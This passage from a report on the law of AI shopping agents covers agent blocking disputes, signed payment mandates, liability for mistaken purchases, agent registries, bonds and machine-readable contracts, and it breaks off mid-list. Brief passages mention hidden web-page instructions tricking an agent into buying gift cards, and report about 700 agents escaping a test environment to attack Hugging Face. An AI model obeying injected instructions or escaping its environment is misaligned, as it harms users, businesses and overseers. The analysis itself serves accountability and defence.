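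Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10. In the August opinion, quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Later in September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, relying more on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. That is the latest reported step, and the contract claims appear undecided as of early December 2026.

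Amazon may find it hard to use contract law against an agent's provider. Muse users who tried to shop at Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". That makes the customers the easiest to sue, and Amazon presumably doesn't want to sue them. To hold Perplexity liable, Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity had accepted the conditions itself or had induced customers to break them. The second argument looks more promising. The August ruling could make the first harder, because people accept the conditions by using the site, and the court thought that the user was the one visiting it.

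In the meantime, Amazon can still block agents by technical means. The Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity, but it did not require Amazon to serve anyone's agent.

### Security and competition

The platforms have serious security arguments. Constantin reports that Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and uses them from secure storage. A shop can't easily check Meta's claim. To the shop's computers, an agent that logs in with a customer's password and hides what it is may look much like a thief who stole it.

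Agents also make ordinary fraud checks less reliable. Mastercard explains that these checks look for purchases at odd hours or from places far from the customer's home. An agent acting on a user's instructions may buy in the middle of the night from a distant data centre. If shops knew which visitors were agents, they could judge them by other standards.

These arguments make a stronger case for requiring agents to identify themselves than for letting platforms turn away agents that have done so. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Customers might miss useful suggestions, but Amazon also has a commercial interest in those pages, and it offers shopping assistants that compete with the ones it excludes. Perplexity has accused Amazon of trying to stifle rival AI tools. eBay's exception for Google suggests that large companies may get access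 on terms that a new competitor could not get.

Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a small shop, which may not want the extra traffic or returns. It is less persuasive for a marketplace as large as Amazon, because an agent barred from Amazon could be much less useful everywhere.

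The right to refuse agents also gives providers a reason to hide them. Perplexity avoided a label that Amazon could have used to block its agent, and other providers might do the same. Providers would probably identify their agents more honestly if platforms promised to admit those that met published security standards. The proposed AI AGENT Act would give users a right to delegate.

### How a signed mandate works

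Payment companies have concentrated on proving what the user authorised. Existing payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, as AP2's documentation points out, and an agent breaks that assumption. AP2 is Google's Agent Payments Protocol. It uses signed mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes one procedure for a user who approves the final purchase and another for a user who is away. If the user who wants a television is away, the purchase goes like this:

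1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one with limits on what it may buy and one with limits on the payment. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code without a language model, shows the limits to the user and obtains the user's signature. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so other agents cannot use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The agent chooses a television, and the shop sends it a signed record of the proposed checkout, including the item and the price.
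3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. Both are tied to the shop's record by a hash, a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the record.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the payment details, such as a bank or digital wallet. That company checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a credential that the agent can pay with.
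5. The agent gives the shop the credential and the checkout mandates. The shop checks the signatures, confirms that the hash matches the checkout it issued and tests the purchase against each limit. Its payment processor checks that the credential is valid for this checkout.
6. The shop returns a signed receipt for the checkout, and the processor returns one for the payment.

A user who is present sees the final checkout and signs the closed mandates directly, so there is no need for open ones.

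In a dispute, an investigator can put the mandates and receipts together and recompute the hashes to see whether anyone changed the records. The records then serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. Google designed AP2 to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for the rest of the shopping process. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep the records or how to decide a dispute.

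AP2 leaves the contents of the signed checkout open, so the shop could include its return period and restocking fee. The agent's signature would then be clearer evidence of acceptance than a ticked box. The signature would still not show that the user knew about the fee, because the user in this example signed only the limits.

A mandate is also only as useful as its limits, and each kind of limit needs a precise definition and a way for software to check it. Good records can count against a user who gave vague instructions. If the user signed only the price limit because the wish about the games console was too vague to check, the record would show that the agent obeyed, which would help the shop defend the sale.

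AP2 treats the AI agent as a potential attacker, so other parties must do their checks in deterministic code. One safeguard still depends partly on the agent, which must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This is to stop it from using one permission for several purchases. A credential provider could presumably enforce this by keeping count.

Visa and Mastercard also have schemes that show a shop which agent it is dealing with. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses signed web requests, according to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*. The shop checks the signature against the agent operator's public key. Mastercard tells merchants to check the same kind of signature, under a standard called Web Bot Auth, and its *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* also covers how to recognise the customer behind the agent. A valid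 signature shows whose agent sent the request, but not that the user wanted this television.

Agents can avoid all these schemes by typing an ordinary card number into the checkout pages meant for people, and most agent orders on Forter's network already go through those pages. Payment networks will therefore have limited control over agents until shops can detect them or banks stop accepting ordinary card details from them.

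### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Under American law, a cardholder's liability depends largely on whether the purchase was unauthorised or merely mistaken. The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The user in the television example told the agent to buy, linked the card and received a television, so the limit almost certainly does not apply.

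Debit cards come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which may be harsher on the customer when an agent exceeds its instructions. The customer's liability for unauthorised transfers is usually $50 or $500, depending on how quickly they report a lost or stolen card, and it can be higher if they ignore a bank statement for too long. But the law does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the card to the person who made it, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary applies this even when a relative or colleague spends more than the customer allowed.

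Software is not a person, so a court might not extend the rule to agents, or it might treat the provider as the person who received the card. In the second case, a customer whose agent spent $900 instead of $600 could owe the bank the full amount. Shops' terms can't make the customer's position worse, because customers can't waive their rights under the debit card law by contract.

Card networks have their own rules for chargebacks, in which the customer's bank reverses a payment and recovers the money from the shop's side. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived and goods that did not match their description. A television that matches its listing fits none of these, even if it suits the buyer badly. The user would have to rely on the shop's return policy and pay the $90. This is consistent with warnings major banks have given their customers.

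If a thief steals the card details and uses another agent to buy things with them, the purchase is clearly unauthorised. The user is largely protected, and the shop usually bears the loss on an online sale unless it used an extra identity check that moves the loss to the bank. It is less clear who bears the loss when a criminal hides instructions in a web page that trick the user's own agent into buying gift cards. The user gave the agent access to the card but did not want the purchase, and the statutes were written before this case arose.

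In April 2026 American Express announced purchase protection for errors by registered agents, along with tools for developers (Fortune, 2026). According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection will apply to US credit cards when a registered agent has sent the company a record of what the customer asked for and the purchase doesn't match it. The customer must first try to return the goods. The protection will cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused, which would probably include a restocking fee. In the spring of 2026 American Express still described the protection as something for "the future" and was developing the specifications for registering agents.

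American Express may reject claims based on subjective requests, such as "best" or "really nice". A request for a television that "works well" with a games console might also be too subjective. The user would have a better claim if they had asked for a particular type of connection or screen speed and the television lacked it. Merchants can also choose to send basket details to help with disputes, an American Express executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

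The pledge is still the clearest example of private rules shifting a loss away from the user, but it may be hard for others to copy. American Express runs its network and issues many of its own cards, so it can decide to bear the cost in return for more business. Visa and Mastercard would have to persuade or require thousands of banks to pay, or charge the providers whose agents made the mistakes.

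## The view that every agent should be registered to a responsible person

American Express's planned register of agents should help its own cardholders. It will do little for a shop that takes payment some other way, and nothing for a retailer whose website an agent has knocked offline. Supporters of general registration want every agent to be reliably linked to a legal person, so that anyone can use the link, including people who had no dealings with the agent before it harmed them. Much of the idea's appeal is that it leaves most existing law alone, since courts already know how to deal with a debtor who has been identified.

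The current versions differ on what goes into the register. Hadfield and colleagues propose private registries that link agents to the people they act for. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have a federal agency register the companies that supply agents. Estonia plans to give agents official identities, and a standard for the Ethereum blockchain lets anyone register an agent without naming a person.

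### From aircraft numbers to agent identifiers

Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, and colleagues made an early detailed case for giving AI systems identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They pointed out that a user may be unable to check whether an AI system has a safety certificate, an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and nobody may know whom to call to shut down a malfunctioning system. They compared these identifiers to those for aircraft, which pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s.

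Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier and making information about that instance available to anyone who deals with it. They thought this was most worthwhile where a system could have large effects, for example by making financial transactions.

An identifier for a chat session doesn't necessarily lead to anyone who can be sued. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Hadfield and others, describes a separate tool for this called identity binding, which connects an agent or its actions to a legal person. The paper includes it among the shared systems that agents will need, much as web commerce needed a common protocol for secure connections. Hadfield's 2026 proposal is largely an attempt to design identity binding.

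### The pseudonymous identifier

The proposal came out of a workshop in August 2026, where 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies discussed infrastructure for agents. It centers on the pairwise pseudonymous identifier, a code that ties an agent to its principal without revealing who the principal is. In existing identity standards, "pairwise" means that each counterparty sees a different code for the same party. If it means the same here, two shops could not compare their records to find out that the same agent had visited both.

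To get a code, the agent must register with a third-party registry, which ties the agent to a principal. The registry can also store an "agent profile" with more information. When the agent later approaches a counterparty, the counterparty may ignore identity, confirm only that the code exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile, which the agent may let it see. The most sensitive data, including the link between the code and the principal, could be held by a neutral third party that discloses it only through legal process after the agent has caused harm.

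Hadfield and colleagues want the profile to vary by industry but to contain some standard parts:

- a "bill of materials" that lists the AI models the agent uses, the evaluations they or the agent have undergone, and the provider
- the principal, meaning the legal person for whom the agent ultimately acts
- the agent's authorisation, including what it may do and who approved that
- other fields that suit the setting, such as a general description of what the agent is trying to achieve

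Agents might have to supply more of this information before they open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

Companies could start the scheme using existing and proposed technical standards, without a new law or government body. That makes it easier to launch but weaker than the slogan "register every agent" suggests. A provider would have a reason to register its agents only if enough counterparties refused agents without a code. A shop that refused them on its own would mostly lose sales to competitors. Banks and chip suppliers seem much more likely to insist on a code, partly because regulators could require them to.

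### A seller traces an agent

Suppose an AI agent orders a product manual in six languages from a small translation agency for $4,000. It pays a $400 deposit in cryptocurrency and promises the rest a week after delivery. Because the deposit was in cryptocurrency and the files will be delivered online, the agency has neither a card number nor a street address for the customer.

Before starting work, the agency confirms with the registry that the agent's code is valid and checks the authorisation field, which allows the agent to commit its principal to spending up to $5,000. It does not ask for the principal's name. After the agency delivers the manual, the agent stops answering.

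The agency now has the code, the registry's answers and the order. It could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to compel disclosure of the principal's identity, as American courts already do in some disputes with anonymous internet users. If the judge found the claim plausible, the agency would learn who the principal is, perhaps a marketing company in another state.

The company might reply that it never wanted six languages and that the agent had misunderstood its instructions. But the company let the registry show counterparties a profile with a $5,000 spending limit for the agent, which looks like good evidence of apparent authority. The agency would therefore have a strong claim for the remaining $3,600. Its claim would be weaker if it had checked only that the code existed.

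A lawsuit may be worth the trouble for $3,600, but it would not be for a $90 return. Hadfield and colleagues do not specify the procedure for tracing a code. They would let others send a request to the registry, but they also want sensitive data disclosed only through due process. A quick request form would make small claims practical. It would also let a shop or a stalker identify a user by alleging some minor harm. A small-claims body that could order disclosure cheaply might be a reasonable compromise, though somebody would have to create and fund it.

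### What the AI AGENT Act would register

Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill appears to have gone no further as of early December. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is mainly a competition bill, and it would make registration a condition of the access it gives to agents. Senator Mark Warner's office published a discussion draft in June, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main components in the bill as introduced.

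The draft would give users of a large online platform the right to appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, manage their accounts and post for them "on the same terms as a user". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Large platforms would have to maintain an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and give outside agents access equivalent to that of their own agents. Amazon, for example, could no longer turn away Perplexity's agent merely because Amazon preferred customers to use Alexa.

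A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, before its agents use such an interface. People who run an agent only for themselves would count as providers and have to register too. The FTC could accept a provider's own attestation, and the FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not clearly require the provider to wait for the result before its agents start shopping.

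The draft's operative text registers providers, but Senator Mark Warner's office describes a registry of agents. Its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) says that only agents registered with the FTC could access large platforms, and *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the bill, promises a registry for "trusted AI agents". Under the operative text, a shop could learn from the register that Perplexity had signed up, but not which Perplexity user's agent had placed an order. The translation agency could use Hadfield's registry to find the marketing company that ordered the manual, but the FTC's would identify only the company that supplied the software, unless the user ran their own agent.

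### Duties that nobody can sign away

The draft also gives agents duties towards their users. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must protect the user's data and may not use it for advertising. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records that the user can see, and get the user's express permission before handing its authority to an agent that another company operates.

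No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive or limit these duties. This would change much for consumers, because Proskauer found that the terms for early AI devices put nearly all the risk on the user. A provider could still write such terms, but could not use them to lower what the user may reasonably expect.

Oddly, however, the draft places most of the duties on the agent, which is software and cannot owe duties to anyone. The provider has a separate duty to maintain reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the draft attributes violations to the provider when they form "a pattern or practice". An agent that bought a $600 television without asking about the games console may well have failed to show ordinary care, but a single purchase is not a pattern, so this rule would not attribute the violation to the provider.

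The user with the unsuitable television could file a complaint with the FTC, but the draft gives users no express right to sue. It treats a violation as a breach of an FTC consumer protection rule, which would allow the agency to seek fines and, under existing law, refunds or damages for consumers. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. A provider whose agents bought thousands of unsuitable televisions might therefore face a serious penalty, and the users might get something back, but a single user who wanted $90 would probably get nothing.

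The FTC could also remove a provider from the register, after which platforms could refuse its agents. This seems a good remedy for a small fraudulent provider. Removing a company such as Meta would shut out the agents of all its customers, including those with no complaint, so the FTC might hesitate. The draft has no lesser sanction within the register, such as suspending one faulty product, though the FTC could write one into its rules.

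The law professor Ellen Goodman, in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), worries about giving the FTC this power. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may fire the commissioners of independent agencies, and Goodman thinks the registration requirement may depend on more independence than the FTC now has. A White House that disliked an AI company could press the FTC to remove it from the register. The draft does let the FTC recognise independent certification bodies, and a provider with their approval would be presumed to comply. That would make an arbitrary removal harder to defend but would not rule it out.

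### The losses the bill leaves alone

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill has no rule for dividing losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authority, and that it does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user. The firm's example is a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a far more expensive booking than the user expected. Even if the provider were registered, the user verified and the booking fully recorded, the bill would not determine who pays the difference.

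The drafters knew about the problem. They would have the FTC set up a working group with the Treasury, the Justice Department and other agencies to develop proposals for preventing harm to businesses and the government when agents act through "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". In the meantime, consumers would be owed duties of loyalty and care, while sellers and third parties would have only the working group.

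The bill would also miss much of the activity that worries them. A retailer with fewer than 50 million customers is not a large platform, so an agent could crash its site without anyone having registered. The bill would let large platforms charge agents for excessive requests, such as checking a price thousands of times an hour (an example from Warner's office), but it would not give smaller retailers the same protection.

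Even on large platforms, registration covers only agents that use the special interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. Most agent orders on Forter's network currently go through ordinary pages, so providers would have to move their agents to the new interface before the register covered much shopping. They might be willing to move if it ended the fights over blocking, and offering access in exchange for registration is probably the bill's best idea.

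### Estonia's official identities and NIST's standards

Estonia wants the state to issue identities for AI agents. In June 2026, an advisory board set up by Prime Minister Kristen Michal agreed that the country should create "AI ID codes", and Michal backed the plan, according to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The codes would let an agent act for a person or company with limited powers that others can verify and audit.

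The most useful part of the Estonian plan is the limits it would let users set on an agent. People who want an AI assistant to handle a task may now have to give it access to all of their rights, services and data. Under the plan, a user could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting within a set amount. Letting shops read that amount would settle some of the disputes about apparent authority that arise when an agent spends more than its user allowed.

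Estonia has an advantage that few countries share, because its residents already use a state-issued electronic identity to sign documents and deal with public services. An agent's ID code could build on that identity. The early uses may be administrative. Under the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* project, people would authorise agents to apply for permits and submit documents. The June announcement did not include a launch date or a rule on liability. Michal said it must be clear "who is ultimately responsible", but the law would have to settle that before an ID code could record it.

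In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. It proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to the agents they use internally. An agent in the accounts department, for example, would have its own credentials and could not use an employee's. This is easier than identifying a stranger's agent at a checkout, because one company controls both the agent and the systems it enters.

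The AI AGENT Act would give NIST 180 days from enactment to identify open protocols, or write model standards where none exist, for checking an agent's identity and registration status. The standards would also cover limited and revocable permissions, immediate notice when a user withdraws one, and auditable records of what an agent did. Goodman doubts that the technology is ready, because reliable records of why an agent did something do not yet exist, and when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible. Goodman does not consider this a fatal objection, since a capable regulator can push the industry to develop the tools. Many of a seller's needs are also simpler. The translation agency has to show what the agent ordered and for whom, which it can do without knowing why the agent stopped answering.

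### A registry without a registrar

ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025, would register agents without a central authority. It is designed for Ethereum, a public blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers maintain. Anyone can add an agent to its identity registry and receive a digital token that points to a file describing the agent and how to contact it. A second registry collects feedback from those who have dealt with the agent, and a third records the results of checks by independent validators.

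This kind of registry has advantages for agents that work across borders. No government or company can refuse an entry for political or commercial reasons, and a counterparty anywhere can look it up. It also keeps an agent's history public, so an agent with a long record of good work can prove it to a stranger.

But the token belongs to a blockchain address, and the standard doesn't require the address's owner to reveal a name. The translation agency could see the agent's good reviews and still have nobody to sue. The reviews may also be unreliable, because one person can create many addresses and use them to praise the same agent. The owner can also sell the token, so a buyer could acquire an honest agent's record and use it to collect deposits.

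ERC-8004 therefore supports trust based on reputation, which lowers the chance of being cheated, but supporters of registration mostly want a link to a legal person, which helps after the cheating has happened. A registered owner could add a verified legal identity to the agent's file, and counterparties could insist on it. Somebody off the blockchain would then have to verify the identity, so the system would again depend on a trusted registrar.

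### Privacy and friction

A registry would hold a valuable list of agents and the people responsible for them. If shops queried it at every purchase, it could also learn which shops each user's agents visited, even if the shops saw only unrelated codes. Hadfield and colleagues recognise the risk and want registries to collect little data under clear rules. Storing the principal's name with a separate escrow company helps, as does a signed credential that the shop can check without contacting the registry. Neither protects users from a court or government that can compel both the registry and the escrow company to hand over their records.

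Profiles can also reveal too much to the other side of a bargain. A seller that learns an agent is allowed to spend up to $600 has little reason to offer the television for $520. A better design would let the seller ask only whether the agent may pay the price already quoted. The field that describes the agent's goal raises the same concern, since a seller could charge more if it knew the user needed the television by Saturday.

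Pairwise codes prevent shops from sharing a blacklist. Each shop sees a different code for the same agent, so an agent that cheated one shop looks new to the next. The registry could warn shops, but it would then have to judge complaints about agents, which is much more work than registering them.

The optional checks in the 2026 proposal keep friction low for ordinary shopping. The AI AGENT Act could be more burdensome for hobbyists, because someone who runs a homemade agent would have to file the same kind of registration as Meta. If 100,000 people did this, the FTC and its certifiers would have to evaluate each registration within 180 days. An exemption for people who run agents only for themselves would solve that, though fraudsters would probably claim it too. Hadfield and colleagues note that people who use no agents may also be inconvenienced if websites start asking them to prove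 that they are human.

### Copied and merged agents

A registry must define what counts as one agent, and for software the definition isn't obvious. Suppose a registered agent with a $600 limit makes 50 copies of itself to search for a television more quickly. If each copy inherits the code and the limit, together they could spend $30,000. If each copy has to register separately, the registry must process 50 entries for agents that may exist for less than a second. Hadfield and colleagues want an identity system to track an agent's "genealogy" and its permissions over time. Here, the system would have to record that all 50 copies share one $600 budget, and some mechanism at the checkout would have to enforce that budget.

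For compensation, it may be enough to hold the principal responsible for what any copy of its agent did, without telling the copies apart, much as an employer answers for all its staff. About 700 OpenAI agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR that Davis Wright Tremaine cites. A single registry entry would have identified OpenAI as well as 700 separate ones. Even so, registration might not have helped the victim much, because the agents had escaped from a test environment and had no reason to show identification.

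Knowing the principal is less helpful for preventing the behaviour from recurring. An investigator would want to know which version of the agent caused the damage and whether copies are still running. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, who propose companies run by AIs, therefore distinguish a "thin" identity, which links an AI to a human, from a "thick" one, which tracks the AI itself.

Merged agents are a harder case. If two firms combine their purchasing agents and the resulting agent orders goods that neither firm wanted, a registry can list both firms as principals. That listing doesn't determine whether each owes half or whether the seller may collect everything from the richer one. The firms could settle this in advance, but a seller would need to know what they had agreed or have a default rule to rely on.

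### From a name to a payment

Registries will also attract people who want to look accountable but not be accountable. Someone could pay a student $50 to register an agent, much as criminals pay people to lend them bank accounts. Even if the registry verified the student's identity, it would have the wrong person. If several private registries compete for customers, the least demanding one may attract the worst agents. Counterparties could refuse that registry's codes, but a small shop would hardly know which registries to trust. The draft AI AGENT Act bars certification bodies that depend on a single provider or platform for most of their revenue. That reduces one conflict of interest, but a certifier with a hundred paying customers may still want to please them.

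The registered person can still dispute the debt, even if the registry entry is accurate. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Josh Hawley promoted a planned bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A registry would make such a rule easier to enforce by showing who deployed the agent, but the injured person would still have to prove recklessness.

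A principal who clearly owes the money may also be unable to pay it. Neither the pseudonymous identifier nor the draft Act requires the registered person to hold assets or insurance. The translation agency might go to court, obtain the name behind the code and find a company formed a week before the order, with $200 in its account. Even with accurate information in the registry, the agency would still be short by at least $3,400.

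## The view that agents should sign enforceable agreements before they trade

The translation agency checked the agent's code and spending limit before it started work, but the two sides never signed a contract. No document settled which state's law applied, what counted as delivery or who would hear a dispute. Some lawyers and technologists think the agent should not have been able to place the order until both sides had signed a contract. They want the terms, the governing law and a forum for disputes in a record that each side can verify before trading.

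This view is the most literal version of the idea that agents must accept binding terms. It requires more than ticking a box. In the main proposals, the agent may produce the signature, but a person or company must take responsibility for it.

### Werbach's three tiers

In *Agents, Inc* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes a three-tier registry for AI agents in which only the top tier requires a contract. He took much of the design from company law, where founders register because they get something valuable in return.

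Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system. Hadfield and colleagues propose similar identifiers.

Standard registration turns the agent into what Werbach calls a "legal-governance object". The register records what the agent is for, who is responsible for deploying it, which data it may use and how autonomous it is. In exchange, the deployer receives legal protections, which Werbach models on limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose their investment but do not owe its debts. Courts could remove the protection through veil-piercing, in which a judge makes owners pay after abuse such as fraud.

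Full registration also requires the deployer to post a surety bond, a guarantee from which injured parties can collect. The deployer posts it through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically when set conditions are met. The deployer must also adopt a Ricardian contract that specifies how to resolve disputes.

The translation agency would have done best with a fully registered customer, because it could have claimed its $3,600 from the bond, if the bond was large enough. If the standard tier's protections include limited liability, the marketing company would be protected before anyone had set money aside, and the agency could end up worse off than with an unregistered agent whose owner was fully liable.

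Werbach expects the scheme to grow without government mandates. Registered agents would produce the information that insurers need to price the risk, and affordable insurance would give more deployers a reason to register. He may be right about participation, but the cap on liability that rewards registration would still depend on the law. A buyer and a seller can agree to cap what they owe each other, but not what the buyer owes a third party, such as a retailer whose website its agent crashes. A legislature or the courts would have to grant that protection.

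A bond could also help where a signature would not. The law professor Eric Alston favours bonded penalties for agents whose principals are pseudonymous, insolvent or out of a court's reach, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026).

### One contract for people and programs

A Ricardian contract is a single document that people can read as a contract and programs can read as data. Ian Grigg introduced the idea in 1996 as part of a payment system called Ricardo. An invented clause for the translation order might read:

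> The Customer shall pay the balance of $3,600 within seven days after the Agency delivers the manual in all six languages. If the Customer has neither paid nor disputed the delivery by then, the Agency may collect the balance from the Customer's bond. If the Customer disputes the delivery in time, the bond shall remain in place until the arbitrator decides.

The same document would carry the clause in a form that a payment program can act on:

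```
delivered   = count(files_received) == 6
due         = delivery_time + 7 days
if unpaid and not disputed at due:  pay 3600 USD from bond to agency
if disputed before due:             hold bond until arbitrator_decision
```

Both sides sign a hash of the whole document, so neither can later swap in different prose or code. In the ordinary case, the program can then count six files, wait seven days and pay without anyone reading anything.

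However, the two forms do not mean quite the same thing. If the agency uploaded six empty files, the program would treat the manual as delivered, but an arbitrator reading the prose almost certainly would not. The contract therefore needs a rule about which form prevails. Choosing the prose seems sensible, but the customer must then notice the empty files within a week, because recovering a payment is harder than stopping one.

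In June 2026 the companies ClawBank and Shodai announced that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated, signed and executed the first Ricardian contract between agents, according to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract*. The announcement is some evidence that agents can draft and sign these contracts, but much weaker evidence that the contracts work, because the legal text matters mainly when one side fails to meet its obligations.

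### Why a completed exchange is not the whole agreement

Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, argue that the industry has focused on letting agents pay and neglected what the parties agreed to. David Fisher heads Integra Ledger, and Bridget McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association. Their plan would create work for ledger companies and arbitrators, which is a reason to examine those parts closely.

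They call the plan "trust in depth", after the practice in computer security of stacking several imperfect defences. It has four layers:

- Human identity: somebody identifiable stands at the start of every chain of authority.
- Entity attestation: the organisation exists, and the human may act for it. Fraudsters already exploit this gap by posing as executives or suppliers in emails, which cost Americans over $2.9 billion in reported losses in one year.
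- Agreement integrity: a permanent record, which neither side controls, shows the parties, the terms, the jurisdiction and the moment of consent.
- Agent authorisation: the agent carries limited authority that others can verify and the principal can revoke, including when it passes work to other agents.

The agreement layer is the distinctive part. Fisher and McCormack object that when two agents complete an exchange today, everyone treats the exchange itself as the agreement. They see three problems with this.

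One problem is that obligations can last for years after an exchange is over. If a customer finds a dangerous error in the Japanese manual three months later, a record of a $4,000 payment will not show whether the agency has to correct it, or who pays if a machine injures someone in the meantime.

Fisher and McCormack probably overstate this gap. The law supplies many terms that a contract leaves out, and they note that even a $20 purchase comes with implied warranties and consumer protection. Two American companies that exchange goods for money have a fairly complete contract even if their agents never discussed one. The gap is more serious for services and for trade across borders, where it may be unclear which country's law supplies the missing terms. For a small seller with foreign customers, the line naming the governing law may be the most useful one in the record.

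Agents may negotiate detailed terms without leaving a record that binds both sides. Each agent might keep its own log, and the logs might disagree. Fisher and McCormack would record the agreement on a blockchain, as evidence that neither side can alter.

A blockchain would work, but signatures solve much of the problem without one. If both sides sign the same document, either copy is good evidence, because neither side could have forged the other's signature. A neutral record adds proof of when they signed, and it survives if one side deletes its agent and its data. An independent registrar with ordinary replicated storage could provide both benefits. Whoever keeps the record, businesses will probably want it to hold only a hash of the contract, since few want competitors to read their prices.

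The remaining fault concerns intent, because contract law assumes that a human weighed the terms and decided to commit. An agent may have followed limits that a human set, but Fisher and McCormack ask how anyone could know and trust that afterwards. A mandate signed before the deal would help, which is why they also need the authorisation layer.

Supporters of this view do not think a $2 request to a data service should need the same infrastructure as a €5 million contract. EU law already recognizes several levels of electronic signature, from a typed name to one with the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. With similar levels for agents' agreements, someone buying a $600 television might notice no change. This answers most of the concern about friction, but the many small purchases would be recorded in little detail.

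Fisher and McCormack are less convincing on deterrence. They argue that a cheat would have to defeat all four layers at once, by forging a human identity, fabricating an entity, manipulating the agreement record and bypassing the authorisation chain. But the student who lends a name for $50 could form a real company, authorise the agent properly and sign a valid contract. The agency would still not get its money, even though no layer had been defeated.

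### Who hears the dispute

The signed record usually names an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose rulings courts will enforce. Fisher and McCormack want arbitration bodies to extend their existing rules on evidence and remedies to disputes between agents. Arbitration suits cross-border trade because a treaty obliges courts in most countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards, whereas foreign court judgments are often harder to enforce.

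But an arbitration clause has the same weakness as the rest of the contract. American courts generally decide for themselves whether a party ever agreed to arbitrate. If the marketing company denied that its agent had authority to sign, the agency might have to win that argument in court before an arbitrator could consider the manual. A mandate that expressly allows the agent to accept arbitration would greatly shorten that argument.

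Some newer schemes try to make an arbitrator's decision take effect without a court. On July 10, 2026, 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched "Internet Court", an open standard for disputes between agents. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) describes it as a single framework for payments, dispute resolution and escrow (a third party holds the money until the deal is done). Escrow removes the need to collect from the loser, but only for the amount deposited. The agency would be far better off with $3,600 in escrow than with an award against a company that has $200.

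*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) addresses the promise to pay more directly. Sharma observes that existing specifications let agents prove identity, delegate authority, keep records and move money, but none makes a party financially liable for failing to deliver a result. PACT would require the contract that both sides sign to include liability terms, and would apply the same requirement to subcontracts. If the agency's agent hired another agent for the Japanese version, their contract would also have to state who owes what if the translation never arrived. PACT is an experimental draft by an independent author and expires in March 2027.

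### Checking the agreement before each act

Werbach's bond and dispute procedure come into play after an agent has broken its terms. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, want software to test each act against the agreement before the agent can carry it out. They call their design the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). For the translation order it would work roughly like this:

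1. The marketing company registers its purchasing agent when it creates it. A founding document, the "Genesis Contract", records who created the agent, with what authority and in what circumstances.
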